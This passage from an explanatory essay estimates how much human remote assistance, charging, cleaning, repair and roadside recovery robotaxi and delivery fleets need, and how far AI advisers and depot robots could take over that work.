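Better software has already taken over some of this work. At Motional, stationary obstacles cause a much smaller share of remote sessions than in 2022. The company also trains its software on routes its staff have reviewed, so each answer may help prevent later requests. Waymo's update after the blackout gave its cars information that should reduce their requests for human help.

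When a car requests help because its own AI is unsure, another AI in a data centre might be able to help because it can be much larger and take more time. The car's computer has to fit in the boot and steer and brake in fractions of a second, whereas a system in a data centre can spend several seconds on one picture, about as long as Waymo's human assistants take.

A better objection is that the two systems might make the same mistakes, especially if one company trained both on the same data. A person is a more independent check, though people also make mistakes, as a Waymo assistant did in the school-bus case. A company could test this fairly easily by giving an AI system thousands of past requests and comparing its answers with those of its best staff. None of the companies in Markey's inquiry reported such a test in its letter.

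AI advisers would have helped in San Francisco because a company can add computing power within minutes, while Motional takes about 60 days to train a new human agent. AI advisers would have done little for the cars in Wuhan if the connection had failed, because an AI's advice has to travel over the same network as a person's.

Remote staff also talk to passengers, the police and tow-truck companies. AI can probably handle many of these calls, and it would answer faster than Waymo did during the blackout. But a towing company can help only if it has someone to drive out and fetch the car. The law may also keep people in the job for a while, since Markey wants national rules on the qualifications of remote assistants, presumably meaning human ones.

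On the earlier estimate, AI advisers could remove about 2.9 of the 7 to 13 hours of support work that Waymo's cars need per 1,000 miles, and perhaps some of the dispatching and supervision. Most of the remaining work would be physical.

### What depot robots can do

Automation has progressed furthest in charging. Starship's newest sidewalk robots, Wing's drones and Outrider's yard tractors can charge without anyone plugging them in. Charging is easy to automate because the vehicle can park in the same place each time, and the company can design both the vehicle and the charger.

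Cleaning is harder to automate, because although an automatic car wash can clean the outside of a car, a robot that cleans the inside has to deal with whatever passengers leave there. Freight vehicles mostly avoid this problem because they carry no passengers. Their sensors still need cleaning, but small wipers and jets can do much of that work.

Automating repairs looks much further off. A robot could probably learn to change a tyre on a known model in a tidy workshop, because the task is fairly regular. Replacing a sensor behind a bent bumper is harder because, as in Amazon's crowded bins, the parts are never in quite the same position twice. None of the fleets described here has reported using robots for either job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots within years and would count on them to do both. Until robots can do this work, mechanics will still have to make the repairs, even if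 software helps them find the faults.

Recovering a stopped vehicle may be the hardest job, because it has to be done wherever the vehicle has stopped. Remote control of the kind Tesla's staff have could avoid some callouts, and an AI could in principle use it too, but it can't fix a burst tyre or a broken axle.

Suppose that AI gave Waymo's cars perfect advice and robots did all the charging and cleaning, but nobody could go out to a stuck car. In the San Francisco blackout, crews had to retrieve cars after about 4 percent of the long stops. If the same share applied on ordinary days:

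0.93 stops × 4 percent ≈ 0.037 retrievals per car per day

At that rate, half the fleet would be stuck at the roadside after about 19 days. The blackout was an unusual day, so the true share may well be lower. If it were 1 percent, half the fleet would be stuck after about 75 days. Both periods are much longer than one or two days, but the working fleet would still shrink long before its tyres wore out.

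A self-driving tow truck could reach the stuck cars, but a machine would also have to attach the tow bar. This is the same problem as connecting an air line in a freight yard, and it is harder if the car is in a ditch.
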